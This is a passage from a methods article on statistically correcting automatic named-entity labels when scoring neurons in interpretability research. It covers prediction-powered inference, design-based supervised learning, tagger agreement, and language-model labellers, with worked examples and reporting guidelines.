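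Researchers can also use the unit's activation to choose which inputs to label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that many crowd-sourced studies ask people to label only the inputs on which a neuron is highly active. These labels show how often the neuron fires on inputs without the concept, but not how many examples of the concept it fails to fire on. The paper accepts oversampling highly active inputs as long as the score corrects for it.

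One hand-labelled sample can correct the scores of every unit in the network. For example, the unit that fires only on the 500 lower-case name tokens in text B has a silver F1 of 0.05, but its F1 estimated from the weighted hand labels is about 0.67, with a standard error of 0.05. If the researcher uses 565 labels to pick the best of several thousand units, the chosen unit's score will probably be too high by luck, so the researcher should check it on a fresh sample.

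### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have developed general methods for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe one that estimates how far the machine labels shift a result, then subtracts the shift. To estimate the share of tokens that belong to names, the steps are:

1. Calculate the share of tokens that the tagger marks in the whole text.
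2. Draw a random sample of tokens and label them by hand.
3. For each sampled token, subtract the hand label from the tagger's label.
4. Average these differences, and subtract the average from the share in step 1.

The average difference is called the rectifier. In text B, the tagger marks 5.6% of tokens and the true share is 10%, so the rectifier is −4.4 points on average. Subtracting it gives 5.6 + 4.4 = 10%. If Sᵢ is the tagger's label for token i and Yᵢ the hand label, the estimate is:

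(mean of S over the N unlabelled tokens) − (mean of S − Y over the n hand-labelled tokens)

The 95% interval for the corrected estimate is the estimate ± 1.96 · √(σ²(S − Y)/n + σ²(S)/N), where σ² is a variance. Because N is large, the first term matters most. The interval is narrow if the tagger's mistakes vary less than the true labels do. If the researcher wants to describe only this text, the tagger's share is known exactly and the second term disappears.

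A correlation takes two corrected averages. For a unit with activation V, the researcher knows the mean and standard deviation of V over the whole text. The unknown quantities are the mean of Y and the mean of V·Y. For the capital unit in text B, the mean of V·S is 0.0535. In the hand sample, V·S exceeds V·Y by 0.0035 on average, so the corrected mean is 0.05. The mean of V is 0.07 and the corrected mean of Y is 0.1, which gives:

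(0.05 − 0.07 × 0.1) / (√(0.07 × 0.93) × √(0.1 × 0.9)) = 0.56

This is the unit's correlation with the gold labels, compared with 0.85 for the silver labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues build an interval for an odds ratio in a similar way. They calculate an interval for each of two averages, with a smaller allowed error rate for each, then find the lowest and highest ratios that the two intervals permit. The same approach works for F1, although the interval may be wider than necessary.

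Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they knew the true answers. In every application, treating the predictions as correct gave an interval that did not contain the true value. The method needed fewer human labels than an analysis without predictions. It needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. The reduction was much smaller for a question about gene expression, from 900 labels to 764.

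Machine labels can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an average by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two, if the tuning weight is optimal. *PPI++* (2023) estimates this weight from the data. The tagger's correlation with the truth in text B is 0.64, so the largest possible reduction is 41%. The table compares designs with 565 hand labels.

| Design | Standard error of the number of name tokens |
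|---|---|
| Random sample, hand labels only | 126 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 98 |
| Random sample, with the best tuning weight | 97 |
| Four groups, sampled in proportion to size | 96 |

The four groups already use all the information in the tagger's labels, because the tagger gives every token within a group the same label. The rectifier therefore has nothing left to correct. Liu and colleagues found something similar. After they sorted the outputs into ten groups by automatic score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

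*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines grouping with the rectifier and gives each group its own tuning weight. This helps when the machine labels are much more accurate in some groups than in others. I think it is most useful when the tagger reports a probability for each token, or when the score depends on activations that vary within a group.

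The rectifier is valid only if the tagger had no access to the hand labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. A researcher therefore can't correct spaCy's labels with the part of OntoNotes that spaCy was trained on, because spaCy will make fewer mistakes there than on new text. Probes likewise should not be trained on the tokens in the audit.

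### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know whether a unit predicts names better than capital letters alone. One way to test this is a logistic regression with the true label as the outcome and both the capital letter and the unit's activation as explanatory variables. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for regressions like this, in which hand labels for the outcome exist for only a small sample. Applied to tokens, the method has five steps:

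1. Sample tokens for hand labelling, each with a known probability π above zero.
2. Divide all the tokens at random into several parts.
3. For each part, use the hand labels from the other parts to train a model g that predicts the true label from the tagger's label and anything else that might help.
4. Replace every token's label with a corrected value.
5. Run the regression on the corrected values.

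The corrected value is g + (R/π)(Y − g), where R is 1 if the token has a hand label and 0 otherwise. Suppose g is 0.05 for a token in the largest group of text B, where π is 400/9,275. Without a hand label, the token keeps the value 0.05. If an annotator labels it as part of a name, its value is 0.05 + 0.95 × 23.2, or about 22.1. If the annotator labels it as an ordinary word, its value is about −1.1.

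These values make no sense as labels for single tokens, but their sum over the group averages 475, the correct number. It would still average 475 if g were 0.5 for every token, because the hand labels cancel the error. A poor g can make the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it in large samples. The method does need the true values of π, which is another reason to save them.

Small labelling errors can make the confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression unreliable. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, Egami and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various categories were in existing datasets, using 100 human labels per dataset. In the misinformation dataset, the language model's labels were 77.6% accurate, and the uncorrected intervals contained the true value in 0.6% of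 trials. Their correction method raised this to 96.2%. The method's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

The original method treats the uncertain label as the outcome. Some analyses instead use the label to explain a unit's activation, as in a difference of means. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the R package dsl can correct label errors in either case. Neither correction fixes a probe already trained on silver labels.

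Analysing the hand-labelled sample alone is sometimes better than using it to correct the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares ways of using labels from language models in regressions. Uncorrected labels produced false positives in 30% to 38% of tests instead of the intended 5%. Correcting them with design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably, but with 1,000 human labels, analysing those labels alone gave the best balance between false positives and other errors. A researcher who has that many should compare the corrected result with the result from the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package, pppower, for estimating in advance how many human labels a study needs.

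### Use in interpretability research

No interpretability study seems to have used prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning to correct entity labels, although the literature is large and one may exist. The closest work is on image models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tests ways to estimate the correlation between a neuron and a concept when people can label only a few images.

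Its best method is importance sampling. SigLIP, a model that relates images to text, estimates whether each image shows the concept. These estimates determine how likely each image is to enter the sample, and the calculation corrects for the unequal probabilities. In a simulation with artificial label errors and a small study where crowd workers labelled images for five neurons, this method came much closer to the true correlations than the other sampling methods. The second source of candidates in text B plays the same role as SigLIP.

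A similar study could be done on language models. Tokens are easier to sample than images in one respect, because the tagger's labels and capitalization already divide them into useful groups. The main obstacle is probably the few days of hand labelling, which researchers use automatic labels to avoid.

### Agreement between taggers

An alternative that takes less work is to run two taggers and keep only the tokens on which they agree. This removes many errors that only one tagger makes, but not the errors they share. Taggers are likely to share errors because many were trained on the same text and can repeat the same annotation mistakes. For example, the current spaCy and Flair taggers were both trained on OntoNotes, and all six taggers in Wang and colleagues' comparison were trained on CoNLL-2003.

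Even taggers with unrelated training data can share a weakness. Suppose a second tagger has the same error rates as the first in text B, and the two make errors independently within each kind of token. Each misses 5% of capitalised name tokens, so both miss about one in 400. But each misses 95% of lower-case name tokens, so both miss about 451 of the 500 (90%), and their agreement that these are ordinary words can't be relied on.

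Keeping only the tokens on which the taggers agree makes the comparison between units worse. The capital unit's silver F1 rises from 0.85 to 0.90, while the entity unit's rises only from 0.64 to 0.66. The filter removes many capitalised words that one tagger had wrongly marked but keeps most of the missed lower-case names, so the remaining labels follow capital letters even more closely.

Two taggers are more useful if they rely on different cues. For example, a case-blind tagger will find some lower-case names that an ordinary tagger misses, and the tokens on which they disagree are good candidates for hand labelling. The researcher still needs to label some tokens on which the taggers agree, to find the errors they share.

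### Labels from language models

A large language model can also supply the labels. It may recognise lower-case names better than an older tagger, but a researcher should check this with the same four groups. The model has its own labelling biases, and it may label entities by a different definition from the one in the study.

Morand and colleagues relied on two language models for ToMMeR, their probe for entity boundaries. One of them, GPT-3.5, labelled the 45,889 training passages. Its labels were incomplete, partly because they left out names inside longer names, so the researchers used the trained probe to add labels and then trained again. They acknowledge that this could amplify any systematic bias in the original labels.

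They then used gpt-4.1-mini to judge the probe's output, because existing datasets label only certain types of entity. The judge accepted about 92% of the probe's spans. Its instructions defined an entity as something that exists as itself, and in the paper's example answer it accepted "second husband". That phrase refers to a person but doesn't name him, so the 92% doesn't measure precision on named entities.

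Five annotators checked 1,800 of the judged spans without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge on 87% of them. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was only 0.36. Kappa is often low when nearly all the answers are "yes", but the disagreements were also more often in one direction than the other. The last column of the table subtracts the average difference between the judge's and the annotators' answers from the published precision, as in prediction-powered inference.

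| Text | Spans checked | Only the judge accepted | Only the annotators accepted | Precision by the judge | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and news | 1,200 | 63 | 39 | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 600 | 80 | 49 | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The human check alone gives these corrections margins of error of about 1.6 and 3.7 points. The corrections also assume that the checked spans resemble those used to calculate the published precision, which may not be quite true. Even so, the corrections are small, and the judge seems accurate enough for a rough estimate of precision.

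This check can't measure recall, because the annotators saw only spans that the probe had predicted. It covers the equivalent of the tagged groups in text B and leaves out the untagged ones, where most of the missed names are. Morand and colleagues measured recall on hand-labelled datasets instead. Recall was 42% on ACE 2005, which they attribute mainly to the dataset's different definition of what to mark. ACE 2005 marks "the president", for example, where the probe had learned to mark "president".

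Language models can also miss surface cues that humans notice. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, asked ChatGPT to label clusters of words that BERT represents similarly. Human judges found 244 of 269 labels acceptable, but only about three-quarters of those precise. Human annotators had described 16.7% of the clusters by a property of the words' form, such as being abbreviations, while ChatGPT did so for only 1.1%.

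Mousi and colleagues explain that their prompt tended to produce labels based on meaning, and that other prompts can target other properties. That tendency is a serious problem for a study of names. If BERT groups a set of surnames because they all start with a capital, ChatGPT may label the cluster "surnames", which is accurate but doesn't explain the grouping. Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT's labels to train probes and rank neurons, so a mistaken description could affect both the probes and the rankings.

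### What a paper should report

A short table can hold most of the information readers need to judge silver labels. The example below is for the entity unit on text B.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tagger | Name, exact version, training corpus, and which entity types count as names |
| Text | Forum posts, with about half the name tokens in lower case |
| Errors among tagged tokens | 11% of capitalised tokens and none of the lower-case tokens are not part of a name |
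| Errors among untagged tokens | 15% of capitalised tokens and 5% of lower-case tokens are part of a name |
| Surface baseline (the capital-letter rule) | F1 of 0.85 on silver labels, 0.59 after correction |
| Unit's score | F1 of 0.64 on silver labels, 1.00 after correction |
| Hand-labelled sample | 565 tokens, with the number from each group, the guidelines and the agreement between annotators |

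Researchers should report uncertainty intervals for the corrected scores. For each error rate, they should give the number of hand labels used to estimate it and the number of tokens it applies to, since a 5% error rate over 9,275 tokens means about 464 errors. They should also publish the hand labels with their sampling probabilities, so that others can use them to score different units on the same text.
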